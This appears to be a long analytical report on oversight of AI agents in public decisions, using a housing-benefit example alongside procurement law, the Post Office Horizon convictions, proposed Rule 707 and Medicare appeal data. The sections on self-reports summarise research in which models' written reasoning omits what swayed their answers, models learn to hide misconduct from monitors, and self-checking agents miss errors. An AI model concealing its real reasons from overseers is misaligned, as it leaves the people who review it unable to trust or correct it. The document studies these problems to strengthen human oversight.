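For the last two effects, whoever controls the executing software must sign an agreement, before the action takes place, to honour the effect. A promise by the platform alone is not enough. When the forum accepts an objection, it issues a signed receipt, which triggers the hold or fence. The executor then signs a record of what it did, but this record is only the executor's claim.

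Pinto lets the platform choose among these effects, so a platform that chooses "none" can comply fully. In one sample result, the binding is valid, the notice has arrived and the window is open, but the platform alone chose the forum, and an objection has no effect on the action.

The software that checks these documents reports whether the platform chose the forum alone, several parties chose it together, a trusted outsider chose it, or the evidence is inconclusive. It never reports that a forum is independent, because signatures can establish who took part in a choice but not whether the forum depends on the platform for money or appointments. If the platform, the forum and the supposed outsider all belong to the same company, having three signatures doesn't improve the result. Pinto regards independence as a judgement about governance and trust, which people have to make for themselves.

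### A window for the housing payment

The benefits office could combine the European standstill with a hold. It would send the tenant its proposal and a decision record early in the month, and keep paying her while the window was open. If she sent in last year's bank statement on the twentieth, the stop would go on hold when the review officer received it and stay on hold until there was a decision. If she agreed that the deposits were income, she would not need to do anything, and the payment would stop on the first without anyone's approval.

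This would work well for a tenant who reads and understands the letter. In procurement, the award decision goes to companies that have just spent money on bids and are waiting for the result. In a rollup, anyone can notice a false balance. Here only the tenant is likely to spot the mistake, so nobody will object if the letter goes to an old address. How often people in her position challenge decisions, and how often they succeed, therefore matters far more than in procurement.

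The office could reduce this danger by starting the clock only when it has evidence of delivery. Without that evidence, it would have to keep paying her and try to reach her another way. It shouldn't rely on reversing the decision later, because repaying the missing money won't necessarily stop her landlord from evicting her. The length of the window also matters, since ten days may be enough for a construction company but too short for someone who has to request an old statement from a bank.

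A tenants' association could still object to the office's published rules, but it would need each tenant's permission to check their account for mistakes.

Bonds would make her position worse. Suppose the office puts up €1,000 behind its claim and requires the same from her. She has the bank statement, so she might reasonably put her chance of winning at 95 per cent. If checking costs her €50, her expected gain is €950 − €50 − €50, or €850. By the formula she should challenge, but she doesn't have €1,000. The formula assumes that challengers can raise the money and afford to lose it, which may be true of companies and cryptocurrency traders. Reducing her bond to €200 would lower the threshold to about 0.21, but she may not have €200 either.

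This objection defeats any scheme that makes claimants put up money to keep their own benefits, but not the challenge window itself, because bonds serve two purposes that the office can meet in other ways. One is to reward people for checking. The tenant already has a reason to check, since she will lose her housing payment if she doesn't. Losing bidders don't need a bounty either, because they want the contract.

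The office also has to discourage hopeless challenges. If tenants could object for free and keep their payments during the review, some would object just to collect another month's money. The office could limit standing to affected claimants and those who act for them, as procurement law limits it to companies with an interest in the contract. It could also let the review officer quickly reject an objection that gives no reason. The 2007 procurement directive similarly allows a review body to check early on whether an application is admissible. The office would still lose some money to people who abuse the process and can't pay it back. It should probably accept that loss, because a few extra monthly payments would do less harm to a public office than an eviction would do to a tenant.

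It would be easier to defend requiring a bond from the office alone. If the office had to pay €1,000 whenever someone proved it wrong, an advice centre could afford to check cases at €50 each as long as more than one in twenty contained a mistake. If the payment were only €100, more than half the cases would need to contain mistakes. But the money would come from taxpayers, so losing it might not trouble the officials who chose the rule. The advice centre would also have to find the tenants who hadn't opened their letters.

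## Acting first and reviewing the system: the case against decision-by-decision procedure

When a review officer hears an objection, the benefits office has less time for other people, such as a new applicant who is behind on rent. Sceptics of decision-by-decision procedure doubt that hearing every objection is a good use of that time. They think notices and hearings mostly help people who open their letters and know how to argue, and that officials can complete every required record without getting more decisions right. They would let the AI agent act, measure how often it is wrong, fix the causes of its mistakes and quickly repay the people it has harmed.

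The arguments for this view come from critics of American administrative law, a critic of human oversight of algorithms, and engineers who design compensation schemes. Most of them would still keep some checks before decisions take effect.

### What procedure costs

*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) makes the broadest case against procedure, though it is about US federal agencies, not decisions by AI. Every required step takes staff away from other work, and steps that seem reasonable one at a time add up. They also tend to depend on the same few people. One White House office, with about four dozen staff, has to approve every significant federal rule and reviews between 415 and 831 agency actions a year. Opponents can use the delay to lobby, and an election may end a project before the agency finishes it. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so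 agencies put effort into protecting their decisions from judges, or avoid actions that would provoke a lawsuit.

Procedure often benefits people who already have lawyers. When an agency invites comments on a rule, industry supplies plenty of information about what the rule would cost, and its estimates have usually been too high. The people the rule would protect often lack the money and expertise to challenge those estimates. Courts may also refuse to hear their case. In 2008 a federal appeals court dismissed a public interest group's challenge to a road safety standard the group thought too weak, because the court considered a statistical increase in drivers' risk too speculative to count as an injury.

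The evidence that procedure paralyses agencies is disputed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted the regulations that federal agencies had issued over several decades, found that agencies still produced many fairly quickly, and concluded that the paralysis thesis was wrong. Bagley replies that the worry is about economically significant rules, not everyday ones, that an agency may issue several weak rules in place of a strong one, and that the total might have grown faster with less procedure. These replies are plausible, but the last is hard to test because nobody can observe how many rules agencies would have issued with less procedure.

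Bagley's argument has since spread beyond law schools. An essay from the Niskanen Center names the writers Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka among the "abundance" liberals who have adopted it. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, replied more narrowly that Bagley asks which procedures the law ought to require but doesn't say where to find the ones that bind agencies now. She finds them in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. So an agency that agrees with Bagley still has to follow the statute until Congress changes it.

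### The scrutability tax

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) offers a theory of why procedure accumulates. Governments need experts and complicated methods to deal with complicated technology, but judges, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the government is doing, and so to control it. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. American law has responded to it in three rounds since 1887, prompted by the railways, the Great Depression, and the computer models and environmental science of the 1970s. Each round made particular decisions easier to review by requiring records, reasons or disclosure. But the older requirements stayed in place, so the system as a whole became harder to understand.

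Caputo calls the resulting delay, expense, defensive paperwork and distance between people and their government the "scrutability tax". His example is the revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page preamble where the statute asks for a "concise general statement". The example alone doesn't show how much of the three years went on procedure rather than science, or whether the comments improved the number.

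Caputo also explains how procedure can produce paperwork instead of accuracy. Companies that regularly deal with an agency aim their comments at assumptions they could later attack in court, and the agency responds by documenting that it considered everything. An advocacy campaign may send in a million form letters, but the agency's lawyers will concentrate on the detailed submissions that lay out arguments for a possible lawsuit. A construction company ready to sue therefore has more influence over an air-quality rule than the children with asthma whom the rule affects.

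Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent decisions as an attempt to shrink government until judges and voters can follow it. In June 2026, for example, *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's power to protect the leaders of expert agencies, other than the Federal Reserve, from dismissal by the president. He thinks the Court is right about the problem but is giving up expertise to solve it. He would use AI to make complex decisions easier to understand, and change the law so that courts can oversee the AI.

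### A dossier, a trigger and deference to audit

In 2025 Caputo wanted AI systems held to the duty agencies have to give their true reasons. His 2026 article relies much less on reasons. He now argues that courts invite post hoc rationalisation when they demand an explanation for each AI-assisted decision, and learn only that the agency can give a plausible one. He would rather courts ask whether anyone has properly tested the system.

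The agency would first have to compile a Model and System Dossier when it adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would have nine parts, which a benefits office might complete like this:

| Part of the dossier | The benefits office's entry |
|---|---|
| Role | The agent proposes stops, and a caseworker reviews each one. The office counts how often caseworkers reject a proposal |
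| Data | Six months of bank transactions, which can't show older loans |
| Performance | The share of past stops that proved wrong, overall and for different groups of claimants |
| Stress tests | Results on test accounts with repaid loans, shared bills and transfers between a claimant's own accounts |
| Monitoring | The error rate at which the office must review or retrain the system |
| Explanations | What the office can reconstruct about a single decision, and how far to trust it |
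| Changes | Each update to the model, with the reason for it |
| Responsibility | The official who can authorise changes |
| Vendor | The office's right to audit the model, and anything that the vendor keeps secret |

The dossier would need more detail for systems with more at stake. Courts could review it with the rest of the record, and people who sue could challenge its gaps. A tenants' association, for example, might point out that the stress tests included no repaid loans. If the office then corrected the agent, every later claimant in the same position would benefit, whereas a tenant who submits an old bank statement helps only her own case.

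His second proposal, the material-model-change trigger, deals with an agency that changes its rule by updating its software. Suppose a new version of the agent starts counting transfers from relatives as income, and the number of stops doubles. Claimants are now subject to a different rule, even though the regulations haven't changed. Caputo would ask whether an update substantially alters the outcomes, the factors behind them, the effect on particular groups, or the basic design of the system. A change in the factors can matter even if the totals stay the same, because someone who applies for disability benefits needs to know whether to send medical evidence or a work history.

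After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. These steps are less demanding than notice and comment. But Caputo adds that an update that changes the standard itself amends the rule, and so must go through the ordinary amendment process. Agencies and their critics would probably fight over which updates change the standard.

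Under the third proposal, deference to audit, a court would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

Caputo expects critics to call his proposal just more procedure. He replies that an agency can reuse one audit across thousands of decisions and automate much of the work, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of the system. He accepts that if audit costs instead rise in proportion to the complexity of the models, the dossier is one more layer of paperwork and the proposal fails. This can't be tested until agencies adopt the proposal.

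### Human reviewers who can't do the job

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they legitimise flawed systems. The agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the system harms someone. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The humanities grants are a bad case of the same problem, since the termination letters carried McDonald's name although DOGE had overruled him.

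Caputo would check the human reviewers. An office could record how often they reject the system's proposals and look for reviewers who approve cases faster than anyone could read them. For the highest-stakes decisions, he suggests requiring reviewers to write down their reasons instead of clicking to agree.

But Green wants agencies to face review before they adopt an algorithm. His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. The agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency needs democratic approval to go ahead.

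Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, likewise argues that people who review a system's outputs see only the effects of choices its designers have already made. In his hypothetical city, an AI system sends more police to districts with more recorded incidents. The extra police then record more incidents there, which seems to confirm the system's predictions. No single patrol looks like a mistake, so a reviewer checking them one by one would probably approve them all. Yet Santoro thinks audits also come too late, and he wants the city to decide before deployment what the system may optimise and when a human must step in. Both he and Green give good reasons to examine whole systems, but neither supports waiting until harm appears.

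### Repairing the damage afterwards

An office that acts first needs a way to repair its mistakes. Recourse, the protocol by Bindschaedler and colleagues that compensates people for damage by AI agents, sorts actions by how far anyone can repair them:

- **Reversible** actions have a reliable undo, such as an edit to a file whose earlier versions the software keeps.
- **Compensable** actions can cause a limited, measurable loss that money set aside in advance can cover. An agent might delete too many rows from a database, for example, and a backup might restore most of them.
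- **Excluded** actions can cause harm that nobody can credibly repair or measure in advance, such as a leak of private data or an irreversible transfer. These need approval or some other firm barrier before the agent acts.

Before a compensable action, the operator must lock up enough money and specify what the agent may touch, how to recover from a mistake, which losses count, how to calculate the payment, what evidence will settle a claim, and the deadlines. If the action goes wrong, recovery comes before payment, because until then a claimant would have to guess at the loss. In the database example, the software restores the backup, measures how many rows are still missing and how long the database was down, and then calculates a payment of up to $1,000.

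Others can then dispute the claim during a challenge window. The window delays the settlement, but the agent can keep acting as long as the locked money covers the open claims. The injured party therefore waits under Recourse, whereas under the procurement standstill the authority waits while people object.

In tests on a simulated database with artificial faults, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8 per cent, plus or minus 12.6 percentage points, relative to a system that only authorised actions and tried to undo their effects. About half the harm remained. Ordinary escrow, in which one company holds the money, did equally well. The blockchain version also protects against a company that refuses to pay, but under one illustrative set of fees, settling an undisputed claim would cost $278, more than a quarter of the maximum payment.

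The detailed figures from one set of runs complicate the case for acting first. Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units, from 5,000 under the simpler system to 2,470 under Recourse. Payments account for only 1,198 units of the reduction. The other 1,332 came from harmful actions that the simpler system allowed and Recourse's stricter rules on what an agent may do blocked. More than half of the improvement therefore came from a check before the action. A version with human approval left 3,967 units of harm, more than Recourse did, but it had no recovery step, so the comparison is weak evidence about human approval itself.

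### An eviction that no payment undoes

Suppose the benefits office lets its agent stop the tenant's housing payment on the first of the month. She complains, sends in last year's bank statement, and gets her money three weeks later. If her landlord was patient, the office can probably make up her loss by paying the arrears, any late fees and some compensation for the trouble. But the money arrives too late if he had already begun to evict her and she loses the flat. He may have let the flat to someone else, and her children may have had to change schools.

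Bindschaedler and colleagues don't discuss benefits, but their rules suggest that stopping her rent money needs approval in advance, even though their protocol is designed to let agents act first. The rules don't treat an action as compensable if its knock-on losses are unlimited, even if the operator has written a maximum payment into the contract. The office therefore couldn't make the stop compensable by promising up to €5,000 for each mistake.

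Defenders of prior procedure can also point out that most of Bagley's and Caputo's evidence concerns general rules, where delay favours the status quo and companies with lawyers. In the housing case, the status quo is that the tenant can pay her rent. The office has the experience and the lawyers, so a free chance to object helps the tenant. Bagley himself insists that no set of procedures is neutral, and a defender can agree with him and still choose the procedures that protect the tenant's home.

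The sceptics could answer with error rates. Suppose the agent proposes stopping 1,000 payments a month and is wrong about 30 of them, whereas caseworkers used to be wrong about 60. The office would be foolish to go back to the caseworkers, and a system audit is the best way to find out which makes fewer mistakes. But a random sample of 200 stopped payments would include only about six of the 30 mistakes. The office could use those six to fix the cause, which would help next month's claimants. The other 24 claimants would still have no payment unless somebody found their cases too.

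A lawsuit over the whole system might not restore the tenant's money either. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision made with a flawed system could disrupt millions of cases, so he would often have the court send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force in the meantime. He makes an exception for a system that systematically denied benefits to eligible people, but the tenant may have trouble proving a systematic problem from one mistake.

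Repayment afterwards still favours people who are good at objecting. She would have to notice the mistake, find the right office and produce the statement, all while short of money for rent. The sceptics are right that many people won't manage this before a deadline, but some of those people won't manage it afterwards either.

The audit also depends on people like her. An auditor who drew her case would have to ask her what the €400 was for, because the bank data can't show it. The office could ask her the same question before the first of the month.

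## Whether the system's own account counts as evidence

A caseworker could also ask the agent why it treated the deposits as income, and it would produce a fluent answer within seconds. Administrative lawyers want the ground on which the office really acted, and if the agent worked alone, nobody else can state it. Auditors give the agent's answer no weight unless outside evidence supports it. Zhao's auditor couldn't clear the emailing agent on the basis of the agent's own log, and Salfeld-Nebgen's hub never reads an agent's reasons.

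### Why anyone would want the agent's reasons

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) make a practical case for self-reports. Their agent investigates computer failures without supervision. In their running example, it learns that programs can't connect to a database and checks the listener, the program that accepts connections. It finds that the listener on one machine is down, revises its plan, and traces the fault to a lack of memory.

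A log of the agent's commands would show that it checked the listener but not why. The agent might have been working through every layer of the system in order, or it might have recognised a code in the error message, and the commands would be the same either way. Vispute and Kadam therefore have the agent record at each step what it intends, what it concludes from the result, and how that conclusion changes its plan.

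They accept that an agent can rationalise in these fields or fill them with plausible but empty phrases. They argue that doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are self-reports too, yet audits still rely on them. People can also test an agent's reports across many cases, for example by counting how often experts reject its verdict when it gave a confidence below 0.7, or by checking whether agents that claim to be ruling out a particular fault actually run a test for it.

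Vispute and Kadam also propose having software outside the agent's control log every tool call, command and file change in a place the agent can read but not alter. After the session, a script compares these logs with the agent's report and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. This would expose an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when it had searched Ashburn. They haven't finished testing the approach on different kinds of work.

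The score covers only what the agent did. An agent would get the same score whichever of the two reasons it gave for checking the listener, so the comparison can't test the part of its report that adds something to the log. Counts across many cases can show that an agent's stated reasons are generally unreliable, but not which reason was the real one in the tenant's case.

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) defends self-reports without assuming that they are accurate. It notes that under Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not its hidden thought processes. It argues that even a post hoc reason reveals a model's priorities and can help an auditor trace them to the training data.

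To test this, they took short rules about fairness and cheating from a dataset drawn from Reddit communities and had a language model write reversed versions. They trained one copy of each of three small models on the original rules and another on the reversed ones. All the models faced 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant discovers that its user is hiding an addiction or money troubles from a partner, and must either keep the secret or reveal it. The untrained models usually justified their choices by citing safety, while those trained on the reversed rules cited self-interest. A system prompt, the standing instruction an operator gives a model, could bring out or suppress this pattern.

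A self-serving reason would give an auditor grounds to look at the training data, but a respectable one proves little, because an operator can get it by changing the prompt. The reversed training examples differed from the originals mainly in appealing to self-interest, so the experiment shows that models pick up a style of justification from their training, but it doesn't show that the justification produced the choice.

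### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have gone much further than Nguyen and colleagues would. For over two decades they have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office used this presumption against subpostmasters, who run its local branches, when its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from their accounts. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon's evidence between 1999 and 2015. The government now accepts that faults in Horizon made this evidence false.

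The law was once stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a statement produced by a computer only after showing that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the rule removed, since a prosecution might fail merely because the evidence didn't meet the rule's technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption replaced section 69 in 2000.

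The presumption can be rebutted. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the accused must first show that the software may have malfunctioned, and only then must the prosecution prove that it worked. Suppose Horizon showed £3,000 missing from a branch. The subpostmaster could swear that she hadn't taken it, but that wouldn't show a fault in the software. A court that presumed the software was right would need another explanation for the missing money, and the obvious one was that she had taken it. Any evidence of a fault would have been inside a system she couldn't inspect. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes the same point about the presumption in general.

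In practice, the law treated Horizon's own account as reliable without requiring the Post Office to provide any other evidence. The tenant is better off, because the record of her deposits comes from a bank, and she can check it against her own statements or her brother's. But she has no second source for checking the agent's conclusion that the deposits were income.

### Attempts to change the presumption

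In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. A year later, members of the House of Lords tried to force a decision. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed in February to bring back section 69. She said the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. In March she offered a more flexible version, which would remove the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The Conservatives' spokesman, Lord Keen, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear.

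The main objection is that making prosecutors prove that each computer system works could cause long delays, because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence. Baroness Kidron, who supported the change, replied that if computer evidence is so common, the law must allow it to be challenged. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, observed that criminal courts still function in countries that require checks on such evidence. He quoted a letter from the minister herself, in which she said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating digital evidence.

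A middle course is to demand more proof of some systems than of others. PROBabLE Futures (2025) would put the burden on the prosecution and its expert witnesses, but vary the scrutiny across three classes of technology: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The UK government has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection software, and leaving out breathalyser readings, text messages and photographs. Either approach answers most of the objection about delay, and both would subject the benefits office's agent to close scrutiny.

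Chakrabarti withdrew her March amendment because the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to deal with the problem through court rules. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. According to its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), it approved some changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The changes would help enforce existing statutory conditions on hearsay (statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert), but wouldn't abolish the presumption.

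Even these changes have been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules. The committee had further meetings planned for July and October. The first appeal over Capture, the system Post Office branches used before Horizon, is on its way to the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish complained in March that the Post Office was opposing the appeal, although it had claimed to have no information about Capture when he first raised the problem. In the same debate, Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system that made it, a problem that no admissibility rule can solve by itself.

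Reinstating section 69 wouldn't have been enough for the tenant. It tested whether the computer was operating properly, and the agent was. Nobody misused it, no component failed, and it read six months of data as the office had told it to. A language model can work properly and still draw the wrong conclusion, so courts also need a test of the method it used.

### Proposed Rule 707

American judges have been drafting a test of this kind. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. But a party might avoid these requirements by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert, for instance through a witness who only ran the system. A committee chaired by Judge Jesse Furman has proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. In his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence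 Rules* (Furman, 2026), he explains that the hearsay rule probably won't help, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Anyone can ask a language model questions, but its answers are only more output from the same system, and it can't be charged with perjury.

The committee published a first draft for comment in August 2025. It applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert if that evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought the rule was premature because no problem existed yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already offering such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.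 Critics also feared that the rule would encourage this practice, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert. Those who said no suggested that unbiased validation tests could show a system was reliable, or that AI might one day be "self-validating". The tests are a reasonable substitute for an expert if someone independent runs them. Self-validation would repeat the problem with Horizon unless someone who didn't control the system could check the result.

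The committee's revised draft, which covers only artificial intelligence, takes a position between the two. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice and a fair opportunity to respond. Furman reported in May that the committee wasn't recommending the rule for adoption yet and would study it further at its next meeting.

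Rule 707 would apply to evidence at trial, but a benefits office could apply the same requirements to its decisions. It would then have to show that six months of bank data were enough to tell income from repayments, that regular deposits were a reliable sign of income, and that the agent had applied this test reliably to the tenant. The office would probably fail to show that the data were enough, even if the agent reported high confidence.

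### Whether models state what moved their answers

The usual reason for trusting an agent's account is that the agent had access to its own reasoning. Researchers can test this by giving a model a reason to change its answer and checking whether its explanation mentions that reason.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

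These models are old, and their rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The setting also differs from the benefits office's, because a hint gives the model the answer, which may leave less trace in the written reasoning than a step-by-step calculation would. Still, the experiment shows that a model can write orderly reasoning that omits the consideration that decided its answer. Other researchers have found that models can sometimes learn to keep misconduct out of the reasoning that a monitor reads.

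The experiment also suggests how an office could test its own agent. Suppose the agent's stated reason for classifying the deposits as income is that they were regular. The office could run the case many times with the same three sums arriving at irregular intervals. If the agent still classified them as income just as often, regularity was probably not the reason. If the classification changed when the sender had a different surname, the office would have found a reason missing from the agent's explanation. Such a test doesn't rely on the agent's own account, but it shows how the agent tends to behave rather than what happened on the day it picked the tenant.

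### Agents that check their own work

An agent may be better at judging the result of its work than at explaining its reasons. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In one example, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. Before finishing, it tries the script on a sample address and finds that the script has misread the address.

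Researchers used language models to find the first point in each attempt at which the agent had a complete solution, and to classify what its later checks concluded. To find out whether that first solution was correct, they replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the task's official tests. The agents checked their work in over 99 per cent of cases. When a check reported an error, there was one 93 per cent of the time. But the agents detected only 61 per cent of the wrong solutions, and when they found no error, the solution was correct only 52 per cent of the time.

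A worked example shows how the same checks can be so good at one job and so poor at the other. Take 1,000 first solutions, of which 310 are correct, which is roughly the share that the averages imply. The agents passed about 90 per cent of correct solutions, so:

| | Agent reports an error | Agent finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| 310 correct solutions | 30 | 280 |
| 690 wrong solutions | 424 | 266 |

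Of the 454 errors the agent reports, 424 are real, but only 280 of the 546 solutions it passes are correct. It misses errors in the other 266, a number this high because wrong solutions are so common here.

If a more capable agent got 900 of the 1,000 solutions right and its checks were no more accurate, about 95 per cent of the solutions that passed would be correct. An office that accepted every solution without the check would still be right 90 per cent of the time. Most of the reassurance would therefore come from the agent's record, which the office has to establish by other means, and very little from the agent's statement that it had found no mistake.

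Checking still helps the agent. It repaired about half of the errors it correctly detected, and its success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last. Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model took over an attempt, checked it and repaired it. After training, the share of tasks these models solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. An office should want its agent to check its own work, as it would want a caseworker to reread a letter before sending it, but it shouldn't treat that check as an independent review.

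Having another copy of the same model do the grading may not solve the problem. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 tended to score its own summaries of news articles above those of other writers. They also found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. AI developers face the same difficulty when they use their own models to assess their systems.

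Yet in Sion and April's experiment, a second copy of the builder's model wrote better tests than the builder. This may be because running a program shows whether it passes a test, while a model's preference for one summary over another can't be checked against anything outside the model. If the office uses a second model to review the agent's proposals, that model should therefore look for the missing loan in the bank's records, not score how convincing the agent's letter is.

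### What the office can do with the agent's answer

The benefits office can safely use the agent's account as a lead. If the agent reports that it found no earlier payment to the brother, the office can ask the bank for older statements. If the lead is false, the office wastes a request.

The office should take the account more seriously when it counts against the agent, because the agents tested by Luo and colleagues were usually right when they found an error in their own work. The office would need to measure whether its own agent is as reliable. Courts give extra credit to people's admissions against their own interest because few people damage themselves with a lie, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an agent, which loses nothing by admitting a mistake. The office should also note how the admission came about, because a caseworker who asks, "Are you sure this isn't a loan?" may get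 agreement from a model that tends to agree with whoever is asking. An objection that the agent raises unprompted is stronger evidence, but even a prompted one is enough reason to check the decision again before stopping someone's rent money.

Everything else the agent says in support of its proposal is a claim that needs testing. The decision record can include "The deposits are income" as the agent's assertion, next to any confirmation the office has found from another source. If the office has found none, the field for confirmation should stay empty, however confident the agent is. The office has to do the testing, because it has the agent, the logs and the means to run the case again. If the tenant had to prove that the agent's reason was wrong, she would be in much the same position as the subpostmasters, who had to find the fault in a machine they couldn't open.

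## Whether people challenge decisions, and whether challenges correct errors

A benefits office that tests its agent's reasons will still miss some mistakes, and a challenge window catches those only if the people affected object. Supporters of challenge windows assume that enough people will object, while sceptics expect most to stay silent. Insurers, platforms and governments have handled objections for years, so there are figures to check these expectations against. But people choose which decisions to contest, so the contested decisions may be quite different from the rest.

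### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

The most detailed figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the US government's health coverage for older and disabled people. Insurers require advance approval, called prior authorisation, for expensive care such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. If the insurer refuses, the patient or the doctor can appeal.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses data that insurers report to the government. In 2024, insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. So of every 1,000 refusals, about 93 were at least partly overturned on appeal and 885 were not appealed. The share appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at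 one large insurer to 19.9 per cent at another.

According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest insurers refused 12 per cent of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. These figures leave out smaller insurers and appeals over urgent requests, and weight insurers by enrolment, so they don't show whether appeals have become less successful. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so there is no 2025 figure for how often people appealed.

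A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. The doctor may have supplied a document that was missing from the first request. The insurer may also have reversed its refusal to avoid being overruled by an outside reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's quality rating. In two other insurance programmes without automatic outside review, insurers reversed only 47 and 43 per cent of appealed refusals, though those programmes also cover different patients.

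KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives federal inspectors' figures for care after a hospital stay:

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that led to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

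People appealed least often against refusals of nursing facility care, and 82 per cent of those refusals went unchallenged, although almost every appeal succeeded. If people had known which refusals they could overturn, they would have appealed these most often. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had a similar pattern in 2022. People appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals of ambulance transport and won about a quarter of the time, but they appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals of medical equipment, where they won almost two-thirds of the time. Even people who won had to wait, because a refusal of care after a hospital stay delayed that care by five or six days on average.

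### Checking the refusals nobody chose to appeal

To find out how many unchallenged decisions are wrong, someone has to check decisions at random. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2022) did this for Medicare Advantage, using a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers concluded that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) gives the count as 33 of 247, so the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way. The insurers' association called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018. That is a fair point about the programme as a whole, but the approval rate is little help in judging whether the refusals were correct.

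The audit found that 13 per cent of refusals were wrong, while 81 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed. The two figures cover different years, and an appeal can bring in new documents, but much of the gap probably exists because people mostly appeal when they have a good case. Applying the appeal rate to all refusals would therefore greatly overestimate the number of mistakes.

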